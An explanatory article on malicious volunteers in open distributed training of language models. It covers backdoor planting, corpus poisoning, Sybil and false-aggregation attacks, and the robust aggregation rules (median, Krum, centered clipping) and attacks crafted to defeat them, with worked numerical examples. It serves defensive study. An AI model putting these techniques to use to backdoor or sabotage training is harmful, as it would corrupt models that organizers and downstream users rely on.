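# Backdoors and disruption by malicious volunteers in open AI training runs

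## How volunteers train a model together, and where one can interfere

In an open training run, strangers lend their computers over the internet to train one shared machine-learning model, much as volunteers donate computer time for scientific calculations through Folding@home and BOINC. Nobody vets these volunteers, who are also called peers. Most want the model to turn out well, or want the reward that some projects offer. A malicious one may want to ruin the model or plant a hidden behavior that survives into the released version. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, count the need to trust each participant among the major obstacles to volunteer deep learning, since a single peer who sends wrong results, by accident or on purpose, can undo the whole group's progress. How one peer among dozens or hundreds can do this depends on how the group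 combines its work.

### From one machine to many

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, a long list of numbers, to reduce its average error on the training data, called the loss. Gradient descent computes how fast the loss on a small batch of data changes with each weight (the gradient), then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

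In data-parallel training, every peer holds a complete copy of the model. Each peer computes a gradient on a different batch, the group averages the gradients, and every peer takes the same step, so the copies stay identical. One step with twenty peers is equivalent to one step on a single machine with a batch twenty times as large. Model-parallel training instead gives each peer only some of the layers, which suits models too big for one peer's memory. Gorbunov and colleagues point out that most model-parallel systems also use data parallelism, keeping several copies of each part and averaging among them.

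A central machine, called a parameter server, can do the averaging by collecting every gradient and sending back the new weights. For n peers and a model of d weights, it must move on the order of n × d numbers at every step, so it becomes a bottleneck as the group grows. All-reduce protocols average the gradients without a central server. In Butterfly All-Reduce, each peer cuts its gradient into n pieces and sends the first piece to the first peer, the second to the second, and so on. Each peer then averages all the versions of the piece it received and sends the result to everyone. No peer transfers more than a small multiple of d numbers, however large the group is.

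Averaging after every step suits a datacenter. Over a home connection, by the estimate of Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, one exchange of gradients for a model with billions of parameters takes tens of minutes, while a datacenter finishes a whole step in under a second. Many systems therefore let each peer train alone for a while. A peer starts from the shared weights θ, takes many local steps, arrives at weights θᵣ, and submits the difference Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ. This is the pseudo-gradient: the total change in weights, which the peer sends in place of a gradient at every step. The group then moves the shared model to

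θ − α · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

where α is a step size. With α = 1 the formula reduces to the plain mean of the peers' separately trained models.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model of 72 billion parameters trained by peers that each took 30 local steps per round. Each step used 192 text sequences of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so one pseudo-gradient summarizes training on about 11.8 million tokens. A peer sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 entries, rounded to two bits, and carried the remainder over to later rounds, which made the message more than 146 times smaller. The peers computed for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results. Communicating so little makes a peer's work harder to check, because other participants see one compressed vector instead of 30 gradients. To check it by repeating the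 work, they must redo 20 minutes of computation on eight of Nvidia's B200 datacenter chips. They would also need the remainders and the optimizer's running averages from earlier rounds, which are stored on the peer's machine.

### What one vector does to an average

Suppose three peers train a model with only two weights by averaging their updates. The first submits (1, 2) and the second submits (3, 2). If the third were honest, it would submit (2, 2), and the average would be (2, 2). To make the average exactly (−5, 10) instead, it needs the three updates to sum to three times that, or (−15, 30). The first two sum to (4, 4), so the attacker submits the difference, (−19, 26).

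An attacker can make the average of n peers' updates equal any target t by submitting n · t minus the sum of the other updates. With more honest peers, the attacker only has to submit larger numbers. If the attacker has to guess the others' sum, the average misses t by 1/n of the error in the guess, so even a rough guess is enough.

The vector (−19, 26) is about nine times as long as the longer of the two honest ones, so a simple length check would expose it. The Covenant-72B run rescaled pseudo-gradients relative to their median length for this reason. If the aggregation shortened the attacker's vector to the median length in the example, about 3.6, the average would be about (0.6, 2.3). This limits how far the attacker can move the model in one round, but the average is still well away from (2, 2), and the attacker can push again in the next round. Robust aggregation tries to address this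 problem by combining updates with a rule that limits the influence of outliers.

Computer scientists call a participant who may deviate from the protocol in any way, alone or in collusion, a Byzantine peer. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. The term covers faulty hardware and laziness as well as sabotage. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, a post on the training software of the company Pluralis, gives the example of a worker who sends random gradients because they take less work to produce than correct ones. Gorbunov and colleagues assume in their proofs that Byzantine peers make up less than half of the group, coordinate freely, and know everything except the honest peers' private keys and the inner workings of a shared random-number generator. Few real attackers would know that much, but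 a defense that works under this assumption also works against those who know less.

### Public data and private data

Much of the research on hostile participants comes from a related field, federated learning, in which phones or hospitals train a shared model on data that must not leave them. Participants send only updates computed from their data, so an outsider can't tell whether the sender of an odd update is lying or just has unusual data. Gorbunov and colleagues cite a 2020 result by He and others that, when peers hold differing data, no method can guarantee an arbitrarily chosen accuracy against Byzantine peers.

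Open runs usually train on a public corpus. Covenant-72B used web text from DCLM for most of its training, and Pluralis's newest run used FineWeb-Edu. In the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, a public random seed determines which examples each peer draws at each step. Anyone with the same weights can therefore draw the same examples, recompute a peer's gradient and compare the two. Federated learning has no equivalent check, so results from that field, whether they favor the attacker or the defender, need to be re-examined before they are applied to open runs.

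Public data alone does not make the check possible, though. Agora, the system behind the newest Pluralis run, splits the model into seven consecutive stages. A contributor's machine holds one stage and receives intermediate results from the stage before, never the text itself. Avraham and colleagues consider it an advantage that no participant ever has the complete weights, because the people who trained the model can then keep its value among themselves. An outsider with all of FineWeb-Edu still could not repeat a contributor's step without the stage's weights at that moment and the intermediate results it received.

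### Where a peer can interfere

The submitted update is the most direct point of attack. A peer can make it up, as in the example above, or compute it by the normal procedure on the wrong data. An update computed on the wrong data is still a real gradient of ordinary length, so it will pass a length check even though it teaches the model something else.

An attacker can exploit training data in two ways. The first is to train on text of their own choosing instead of the text the project assigned. Covenant-72B tried to discourage this with a validator, a participant who scores each update partly by whether it improves the model more on its sender's assigned data than on other data. The second is corpus poisoning, in which the attacker places malicious text in the shared corpus and lets honest volunteers train on it. The attacker does not need to join the run to do this. Gorbunov and colleagues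 take the dataset as given, and their classification of attacks omits corpus poisoning. It consists of false gradients, false aggregation, slander of honest peers, and other breaches of protocol, such as refusing to send data in time.

False aggregation is possible wherever peers do the averaging for one another. In a group of 16 under Butterfly All-Reduce, each peer determines what everyone receives for one sixteenth of the weights. A dishonest peer can return any numbers for its share while its own update looks normal. Accidental failures at this step also do harm. Snewin describes a case with three machines, each responsible for a third of the gradient. When one drops out halfway, its third goes unaveraged and the remaining copies start to drift apart. In the live run, some machines at times averaged with only a tenth of their peers.

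The two largest open runs of 2026 did not rely on strangers to do the averaging. In Covenant-72B, every peer downloaded the selected updates and averaged them itself, which was practical because the updates were heavily compressed. Control over the result shifted to the validator, who selected at most 20 updates per round. In Agora, only machines belonging to Pluralis do the averaging. Avraham and colleagues give reliability as the reason, but the rule also keeps malicious contributors out of the role. Contributors can still influence the result through the weights their machines submit. Every twentieth step, Agora averages a rotating 5 percent of the weights themselves, and each contributor counts in proportion to the number of samples its machine has processed since the last round. The contributor's own software keeps that tally, so somebody who managed to alter the software could presumably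 inflate it and count for more.

Finally, an attacker can join under many names, which is called a Sybil attack. Enough false names defeat a defense that relies on an honest majority. Gorbunov and colleagues propose counting newcomers' contributions only after they have computed gradients honestly for many consecutive steps, which makes an attacker's influence proportional to computing power instead of the number of names. This doesn't stop an attacker with a great deal of computing power. Each peer in Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight B200 chips, so taking 11 of the 20 places would have required 88 chips if every identity did its own work. That is more than a hobbyist could afford, but well within the means of a company or a state.

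Sybils also make it harder to tell who took part. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 distinct network identities during the run. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants because identities can change owners, but that holds only if nobody held several identities at once.

### The runs so far

The first projects of this kind trusted their participants or selected them. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), a paper on preventing any one participant from obtaining the weights of a jointly trained model, describes a community run that took 22 days on consumer hardware. The same training would have taken over three months on a standard server with eight V100 chips. The organizers admitted machines from an allow-list and assumed that all gradient computations were correct. Two later, larger runs, INTELLECT-1 with 10 billion parameters and Psyche Consilience with 40 billion,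 also admitted only approved participants, according to Lidin and colleagues.

In 2025, Pluralis opened its Node-0 run to the public and trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards. To guard against hostile participants, it checked that each contributor's code was intact, which Snewin calls "a weak form of verification". Snewin lists Byzantine-tolerant optimization and verification of each stage's work as still to be added.

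Covenant-72B followed in March 2026 and was the largest run of its kind at that time, open or closed. The peers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with the hardware could register through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants, so the "volunteers" were paid, but nobody had selected them. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates each round and 16.9 had theirs included. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. The newsletter Import AI drew the same comparison in *ImportAI 449* and noted that LLaMA 2 dates from 2023. After the open phase, the team made the chat version by fine-tuning the model offline, without strangers' updates, on another 14.8 billion tokens, mostly conversations and worked tasks.

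A month later Covenant AI, the company behind the run, left Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026), its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling it single-handedly and of cutting off payments to Covenant's projects. Steeves responded without addressing the charges. Whoever is right, the dispute was about the people who run the network, and a threat model that covers only malicious volunteers omits them.

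Pluralis followed up in July 2026 with Pluralis-8B, the run that Agora was built for. It trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, using 330 contributor machines that joined a total of 669 times and left 607 times. Contributors could host only the middle stages of the model, while Pluralis kept the first and the last. A service called the Authorizer checked the software package of every machine that tried to join. Pluralis has no privileged access to those machines, so the value of the check depends on how hard it is for their owners to fake a passing result.

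CrowdGPT, another 2026 project, is far smaller and at a much earlier stage. Its first model has random starting weights, and a community has yet to train it. The model card, CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, gives the size as about 657 million parameters in one place and 502 million in another; the layer dimensions on the card add up to the larger figure, while the file sizes fit the smaller. The card provides checksums, short fingerprints that let participants confirm that nobody has tampered with the weights they download, but it mentions no check on the updates that volunteers send back.

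## Stopping a run and planting a hidden behavior as two different goals

A malicious volunteer may want to wreck a training run or plant a backdoor in the model, and these goals call for nearly opposite tactics. A saboteur wants to raise the model's average error as much as possible, while someone planting a backdoor wants to leave it unchanged, because a visible change would prompt the organizers to look for the cause.

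### Two definitions

Researchers usually call an attempt to stop a training run an untargeted attack and an attempt to plant a hidden behavior a targeted attack. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, define an untargeted attack as one that keeps the model from reaching near-optimal performance on its main task. A targeted attack, which they also call a backdoor, changes what the model does on a few chosen sub-tasks while leaving its overall performance intact. Their examples include an image classifier that labels certain green cars as birds but gets other cars right, and a text model that suggests a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is".

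To make this exact, let L(θ) be the clean loss of a model with weights θ, and fix a budget of time and computing power. With only honest volunteers the run would end at weights θₕ, and under attack it ends at θₐ. Disruption succeeds if

L(θₐ) ≥ L(θₕ) + Δ

where Δ is the least damage that the attacker would count as a success. Fixing the budget means that slowness counts as damage too. A run that needed two more months to produce a good model still has a higher loss on the day the money runs out.

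For a backdoor, let T(x) be an ordinary input x with the trigger added, and let A(θ) be the attack success rate: the share of such inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The attacker tries to

maximize A(θₐ) while keeping L(θₐ) ≤ L(θₕ) + ε

where ε is a small margin. Two honest runs never end at exactly the same loss, so if ε is smaller than the usual difference between them, the organizers have nothing to notice. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, use a threshold instead of a maximum. Their attacker wins if the success rate is at least α when the owner deploys the model, at a time the attacker does not know, and if accuracy on clean inputs has held up. They set α at 0.5 in their experiments.

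If Δ is larger than ε, no finished model can meet both definitions. An attacker can still pursue both goals at different points in the same run.

### Why the average hides a trigger

Suppose a trigger occurs in one input per million and raises the loss by 10 whenever it appears. The average loss then rises by 10 / 1,000,000, or 0.00001. Pluralis-8B, which finished with a training loss of 2.41, would have finished at 2.41001.

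The Pluralis model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256, and guessing uniformly among them would give a loss of about 11.8. Adding 10 units to the model's usual loss of 2.41 would make it do worse than uniform guessing on every triggered input, and nobody watching the loss curve would notice.

Scoring updates on random data doesn't help much either. A validator who tests an update on 1,000 random inputs has about one chance in a thousand of drawing any that contain the trigger. Checking the inputs with the highest loss would work better than checking the average, since a jump of 10 units on a single input stands out. But this only works if the trigger is in the test data, and an attacker can pick a string of characters that nobody has ever written.

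Seddik and colleagues also found that accuracy on clean images did not reveal a backdoor in a small image classifier, trained on a standard collection of tiny photographs. The trigger was a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, which malicious trainers added to 30 percent of the images in their batches. With half of the 100 trainers malicious and no checks, the patch worked 99.5 percent of the time. When the owner checked a tenth of the training steps and gave less work to the trainers it caught, the patch worked 7.2 percent of the time. Accuracy on clean images was 80.09 percent with the working backdoor and 80.06 percent with the suppressed one.

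### Five practical differences

| Question | Disruption | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Does the loss curve show it? | Yes, unless the damage is slight | No |
| Must the effect last until release? | No | Yes |
| How many contributions does it take? | One can be enough if nothing limits its size | Usually many |
| Does restoring a checkpoint undo it? | Yes, at the cost of the work done since | Only if the checkpoint predates the attack |
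| Whom does it harm? | The people training the model | The people who use it, and others |

Delaying a run by a month achieves something for a saboteur even if the model turns out fine, but a backdoor is useless if it fades before release. An attacker who knew the last training step could simply poison the final few, so Seddik and colleagues assume that the owner keeps the schedule private. Open runs are less private. Avraham and colleagues describe a public dashboard that showed Pluralis-8B's loss and throughput during training. Even so, the end of an open run is hard to predict. Pluralis-8B stopped after 60,000 steps, although its learning-rate schedule extended to 154,900. In the Covenant-72B run, Lidin and colleagues lengthened the schedule partway through because too few peers were taking part.

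Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* that one oversized update is enough to damage a training run, so excluding its sender afterwards is too late. Their warning concerns Templar-1B, a 1.2-billion-parameter predecessor of Covenant-72B.

Planting a backdoor usually takes more persistence than stopping a run. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 participants in each round, while attackers tried to make it read certain writers' sevens as ones. They compared one attacker in every round (3.3 percent of participants) with one in every tenth round (0.33 percent), and concluded that the attack weakened once attackers made up less than 1 percent of participants. But honest participants also held correctly labeled sevens from the same writers, and training on them helped undo the attack.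 Honest volunteers in an open run would have no examples that correct a nonsense trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), the attacker trains a backdoored copy of the model before the run begins, then uses it to inject the backdoor gradually during training. Souly and others planted a backdoor by poisoning the training corpus with only 250 documents.

Restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, is the standard remedy for a run that has gone wrong. Agora saved one every 500 steps, which was every eight hours at the average pace of Pluralis-8B. If the organizers had noticed an act of sabotage at once, they would have lost at most about eight hours of work. An attacker who kept coming back could still delay the run, so the organizers would also have to find and exclude the attacker. A backdoor gives the organizers no reason to restore a checkpoint until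 someone discovers it. They then have to work out which checkpoints are older than the attack, perhaps by replaying the run from its training log.

Disruption wastes the volunteers' electricity and the organizers' time, while a backdoor harms people who may never have heard of the run. The attacker in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* wants the model to answer unsafe prompts, so the victims may not even use the model. Organizers therefore have a stronger selfish reason to defend against disruption than against backdoors.

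### Cases near the boundary

Some attacks have features of both goals, such as a trigger that makes the model produce gibberish. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) lists denial of service, compliance with forbidden requests, and the extraction of private text among the behaviors that attackers can plant during pretraining. The harm resembles disruption, but the attack is a backdoor because the run goes normally and the model works until someone uses the trigger. An attacker could use the trigger to make a product fail at a chosen moment.

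A slowdown too slight to notice is disruption with a very small Δ. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on more than 75 attack setups in which malicious machines corrupted the signals passing between stages of a model. It caught the most damaging attacks more reliably and sometimes missed weak ones. They argue that the missed attacks have a negligible effect on training, which is reasonable for a single run, since a 1 percent slowdown over 40 days adds less than ten hours. Such a slowdown would also be very hard to prove. Pluralis-8B had a slightly higher loss than a centrally trained reference model, and Avraham and colleagues attribute the gap to differing hardware, incomplete averaging and machines joining and leaving. The reference run covered only the first 27,000 steps, so later steps can't be compared.

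Sabotage sometimes differs from honest work only in intent. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies a form of reinforcement learning in which participants share answers written by their copies of the model. A malicious participant can slow everyone down by sending very long answers. The paper's defenses stopped every other attack it tested, but not this one, because honest answers can be long too. Organizers can limit the damage by capping answer length, but this doesn't identify who meant harm.

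A bias with no trigger fits neither definition well. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) traces articles from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, in Common Crawl, the public web archive from which many training corpora come. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concedes that this is tiny beside billions of pages, but expects it to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Such a bias would barely change the clean loss. However, people ask about politics all the time, so a tester could expose it with ordinary questions. It therefore makes more sense to call this a targeted attack without a trigger than to treat the subject as the trigger, like the green cars, and to keep "backdoor" for behavior that ordinary use would almost never reveal.

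A missing skill is closer to disruption than to a backdoor. Suppose an attacker ruins a model's Welsh, and Welsh makes up one in 10,000 of its ordinary inputs. If the loss on Welsh rises by 3 units, the overall average rises by only 0.0003. Sun and colleagues would call this a targeted attack, since it affects a chosen sub-task. A defender can find the damage by testing each skill separately, without knowing a secret trigger, but the same tests would miss a backdoor.

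Finally, an attacker can use disruption to cover a backdoor. The definition of a backdoor limits the clean loss only in the finished model, so the loss can rise temporarily during training. Around step 40,000 of Pluralis-8B, many contributors left at once and the loss jumped, then recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. Avraham and colleagues suggest ordinary causes, such as an outage at a computing provider, and there is no sign of sabotage. But a staged exit would look the same, and would give an attacker who stayed a larger share of the average. In a stage with 16 equally fast machines, each machine's share would grow from a sixteenth to a sixth if ten left. An attacker might also crash the run after planting the backdoor, hoping that the organizers restore a checkpoint that already contains it. Organizers who catch a saboteur therefore still need to look for a backdoor.

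### Stated motives and documented attacks

The people who have explained publicly why they attack AI training mostly want disruption. The clearest case is Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its website, which calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The project gives website owners links to poisoned data to hide in their pages, where AI companies' crawlers can collect it. According to an insider who spoke to The Register, the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs, and the project's members work for major US AI companies. If the poisoning worked, the model would write worse programs, a result similar to the missing skill.

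Poison Fountain targets companies' web crawlers, not volunteer runs, but the same text could reach a volunteer run through a public corpus. This is unlikely for Pluralis-8B because its training data came from a corpus published in 2024. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for forum software, hides links to the poisoned pages from human readers and by default instructs crawlers to avoid those pages, so only crawlers that ignore the instruction should collect them.

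TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) says the movement aims to feed future models bad information until they become less useful. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit community devoted to data poisoning had gained 46,000 followers since January. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries usually draw on pages retrieved at the time of the search, so this doesn't show that the false claim had entered any model's weights. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience?* (2026) compares data poisoning to older workplace sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls.

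It is unclear how many of these people would attack a volunteer run. Somebody who objects to companies taking text without permission might not object to a community project, but an opponent of machine intelligence itself would.

Paying participants creates another motive. In their paper on Templar-1B, Lidin and colleagues describe peers who might copy someone else's update, or register several times and submit the same one, to get paid without doing the work. They also note that peers trying in good faith to earn more can send faulty updates. Both groups can harm the model without wanting to. Someone planting a backdoor has reason not to publish a manifesto, so the lack of one is weak evidence about how many people would like to try.

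The reports on Templar-1B, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B describe no confirmed malicious attack on a volunteer run. Lidin and colleagues write that rescaling updates greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine peers in Templar-1B, which suggests that there were some, but they do not say what those peers did or whether it was deliberate. During Pluralis-8B, the Authorizer refused 3.3 million requests to join, more than 99.5 percent of them because the run was full or the request was malformed. The rest included requests from modified software, but also from outdated software and machines behind closed firewalls.

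All three runs produced models roughly comparable to centrally trained ones, which is good evidence that nobody seriously disrupted them. But these results provide hardly any evidence against a backdoor, since a run with a successful backdoor would have produced the same results.

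## Disruption attacks and robust aggregation

The simplest way to sabotage a run is to compute a correct gradient and submit it with its sign reversed, which pushes the loss up instead of down. Suppose f of n peers do this while the honest peers all submit roughly the same gradient g. The average is then (n − 2f)/n · g. With 5 malicious peers out of 25, the model still moves in the right direction, at 60 percent of its normal speed. The five would have to submit reversed vectors more than four times as long as g to reverse the average.

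A large random vector does more damage and takes almost no work to produce. One attack that Dolatabadi and colleagues describe replaces every entry with a random draw from the standard normal distribution. In an update for a model the size of Pluralis-8B, that would give a vector about 93,000 units long (the square root of the number of weights), so a length check should catch it easily.

A delayed gradient is harder to recognize. The attacker resubmits a gradient from k steps ago. It has an ordinary length and was correct when it was computed, but the model's weights have changed since then. A slow computer or a bad connection can cause the same delay by accident.

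### Rules that replace the average

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that the attack in the earlier three-peer example works against any fixed weighted average, so a robust rule has to combine the updates another way.

The coordinate-wise median handles each weight separately. If xᵢ is the update from peer i and (xᵢ)ⱼ is its entry for weight j, the rule outputs

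medianⱼ = the median of (x₁)ⱼ, (x₂)ⱼ, …, (xₙ)ⱼ

In the example, the updates were (1, 2), (3, 2) and (−19, 26). The median of 1, 3 and −19 is 1, and the median of 2, 2 and 26 is 2, so the result is (1, 2). This is close to the (2, 2) the group would have reached with an honest third peer.

The trimmed mean also works weight by weight. It sorts the n values, drops the largest βn and the smallest βn, and averages the rest:

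trimmed meanⱼ = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β) · n)

With three peers and β = 1/3, only the middle value remains, so the result is again (1, 2). With more peers, the trimmed mean uses more of the honest work than the median does.

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested both rules on a classifier of handwritten digits. The malicious machines trained on wrong labels, with every digit y replaced by 9 − y. When 5 percent of the machines were malicious, accuracy fell from 88.0 to 76.8 percent under plain averaging but was 87.2 percent with the median.

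Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, selects one peer's whole update and discards the others. An obvious way to select it would be to take the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the rest. This works against one attacker but fails against two. The first submits a vector so far away that it drags the center of the group with it, and the second submits a vector at the new center. Krum avoids the problem by ignoring distant updates. It gives each update the score

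s(i) = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ closest to xᵢ

and uses the update with the lowest score.

Krum keeps only one update per round, so it discards most of the honest work. In a round of Covenant-72B with 20 selected peers, it would discard 19 updates, each of which took eight datacenter chips 20 minutes to compute. MultiKrum, an extension that averages several well-scored updates, performs better in practice. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, nine years after Krum appeared.

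Centered clipping keeps every update but limits how far each can pull. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, start from a guess v, usually the previous round's result, and compute

v_new = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

An update within distance τ of v counts in full. If an update is farther away, the rule shortens its difference from v to length τ, so no peer can move the result by more than τ/n. In the three-peer example, with v = (2, 2) and τ = 2, both honest updates count in full. The attacker's difference of (−21, 24) shrinks to about (−1.3, 1.5), and the result is about (1.6, 2.5).

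Most of this research assumes that a trusted server applies the aggregation rule. Gorbunov and colleagues adapted centered clipping to Butterfly All-Reduce, where each peer aggregates one piece of the gradient and may cheat on it. If the clipping step is repeated until the result stops changing, the clipped differences between the peers' gradients and that result add up to zero. The peers can check this with little communication. After the aggregator has committed to a result, they draw a random direction, and each publishes a single number that measures how far its own clipped difference points in that direction. If these numbers don't add up to zero, at least one peer has cheated.

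The compression open runs need can also make the coordinate-wise median unusable. In Covenant-72B, each peer sent only 64 of every 4,096 entries in its update, leaving the rest at zero. The median would therefore be zero for any weight that fewer than half of the peers had included. Unless most peers happened to choose the same entries, the model would hardly learn anything.

### What the theorems guarantee

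Each of these rules has a convergence theorem about how close training gets to a good model despite the attackers, and the theorems differ more in their assumptions than in their guarantees.

| Rule | Byzantine peers allowed | Assumption about honest gradients | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | Somewhat less than half | Limited variance and skew | Error close to the best possible if each peer has enough data |
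| Trimmed mean | Less than half, and no more than the share β trimmed from each end | Extreme values are exponentially rare | Error of the best possible order |
| Krum | f such that 2f + 2 < n | Noise is small compared with the gradient | Training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat |
| Centered clipping with momentum | Up to 10 percent | Limited variance | Average squared gradient shrinks toward zero as training continues |

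All four results assume that honest peers draw their data from the same distribution, which a public corpus makes plausible.

The first two guarantees concern a setting in which n peers each hold b training examples. Yin and colleagues proved that if a share δ of the peers is Byzantine, no method can guarantee an error below the order of

δ/√b + 1/√(n·b)

The first term is the error that attackers add, which stays the same as more peers join if the attackers' share is constant. The second is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as more peers bring more data. Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal at 100 peers if 10 percent are malicious. Beyond that size, recruiting more peers improves accuracy only slightly unless it also lowers the attackers' share.

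The trimmed mean matches this rate when the loss surface is bowl-shaped with a single minimum. The median does too, apart from an extra error of order 1/b. Neural networks have far more complicated loss surfaces, for which the theorems guarantee only that training at some point reaches weights where the slope is small.

The formula also leaves out the number of weights, d. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if the only assumption is that the gradients have bounded variance, the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean is √d times the best achievable. For Pluralis-8B, √d is about 93,000, which makes the guarantee too loose to be of practical use, although the error on real gradients is probably much smaller than the worst case.

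Krum's assumption is demanding in a different way. Let S be the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one. The theorem requires ‖g‖ > η · S, where

η = √( 2 · ( n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2) ) )

With 5 malicious peers out of 25, η is about 11.3, so the true gradient must be more than 11 times as long as the noise. With 11 out of 25, η is about 59. Peers can reduce the noise by using larger batches, but cutting it by a factor of 11.3 takes a batch about 127 times as large. As training approaches a minimum, the gradient shrinks toward zero while the noise remains, so the condition eventually fails. This is why Blanchard and colleagues can only guarantee that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat.

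For centered clipping, let δ be the fraction of attackers and ρ² a bound on the expected squared distance between two honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the expected squared error is at most 4,000 · δ · ρ² if δ is at most 0.1 and the starting guess is good. They also showed that no rule can guarantee an error below δ · ρ². The bound therefore grows with δ and ρ as slowly as any rule's can, but with 10 percent attackers it still allows a typical error 20 times the distance between honest updates. They did not try to optimize the constant of 4,000, and the rule did far better in their experiments.

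Karimireddy and colleagues also found that Krum and the median can fail with no attackers. If each honest value is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the true mean is 0, but with an odd number of peers both rules return +1 or −1. In a more realistic test, 16 machines learned to recognize digits from a training set in which each digit was half as common as the previous one. Models trained with Krum and the median reached only about 75 percent accuracy, which is the combined share of the two most common digits. The models had learned only those two, because the gradients for the other eight looked like outliers.

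This is worrying for language models, since Karimireddy and colleagues say extreme gradients are common in language tasks. A rule that discards outliers might discard what a few peers learned from a rare language, leaving the model without a skill, just as a saboteur would have wanted. Large batches reduce the risk. In the digit test, each machine computed its gradient on a single image, whereas one update in Covenant-72B covered 5,760 text sequences, which gave most peers a similar mixture of common and rare text.

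### Attacking the direction

The theorems for Krum and the median limit the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, pointed out that the aggregate's direction matters more than this distance. A small step reduces the loss only if the inner product of the aggregate and the true gradient is positive, meaning that the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. When the true gradient is short, the aggregate can be close to it and still point the opposite way.

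In an inner product manipulation attack, every colluder submits −ε times the average honest gradient, with ε chosen to suit the defense. Setting ε = 1 gives plain sign flipping. A large ε works against defenses that take the median. For example, if three honest peers submit −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers submit −4 and −2, the median is −0.1. The model then moves in the wrong direction, even though an honest peer submitted the median value.

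A small ε works against Krum. In another of their examples, six honest peers submit 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three colluders all submit −0.1. Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbors, then selects the value with the lowest score. Each colluder is at distance zero from the other two and scores 0.0244. The best honest value scores 0.0304, so Krum selects −0.1. Colluders can gain this advantage by submitting identical vectors, while honest peers' vectors always differ a little.

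Xie and colleagues tested the attack with 25 workers training a model to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. With 12 malicious workers, the median failed for every positive ε they tried. Training stalled even at ε = 0, when the attackers submitted only zeros. With 11 malicious workers, Krum failed at ε = 0.1 but not when ε was large.

Plain averaging would have worked better against the small vectors that defeated Krum. With 11 of 25 workers submitting −0.1g, the average is (14 − 1.1)/25 · g, or about 0.52g, so the model keeps learning at about half speed, whereas Krum picks an attacker's vector and moves the model backwards.

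Earlier experiments had missed these weaknesses because they used the wrong attacks. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against very long reversed gradients, which are the easiest for it to reject. According to Xie and colleagues, the wrong labels in Yin and colleagues' experiment probably produced gradients on both sides of the honest ones. Such gradients largely cancel out in a median.

### How little is enough

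*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) shows how far colluders can shift their updates while staying within the spread of honest ones. Honest peers train on different batches, so their values for each weight scatter around a mean μ with standard deviation σ. The colluders all submit μ + zσ for that weight. If enough honest values lie further out in the same direction, the colluders' value becomes the median.

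In one example, 24 of 50 peers are malicious. A majority is 26, so the colluders need two honest peers whose values lie beyond their own. Baruch and colleagues therefore choose z so that (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96 of a normal distribution lies below it, which gives z = 1.75.

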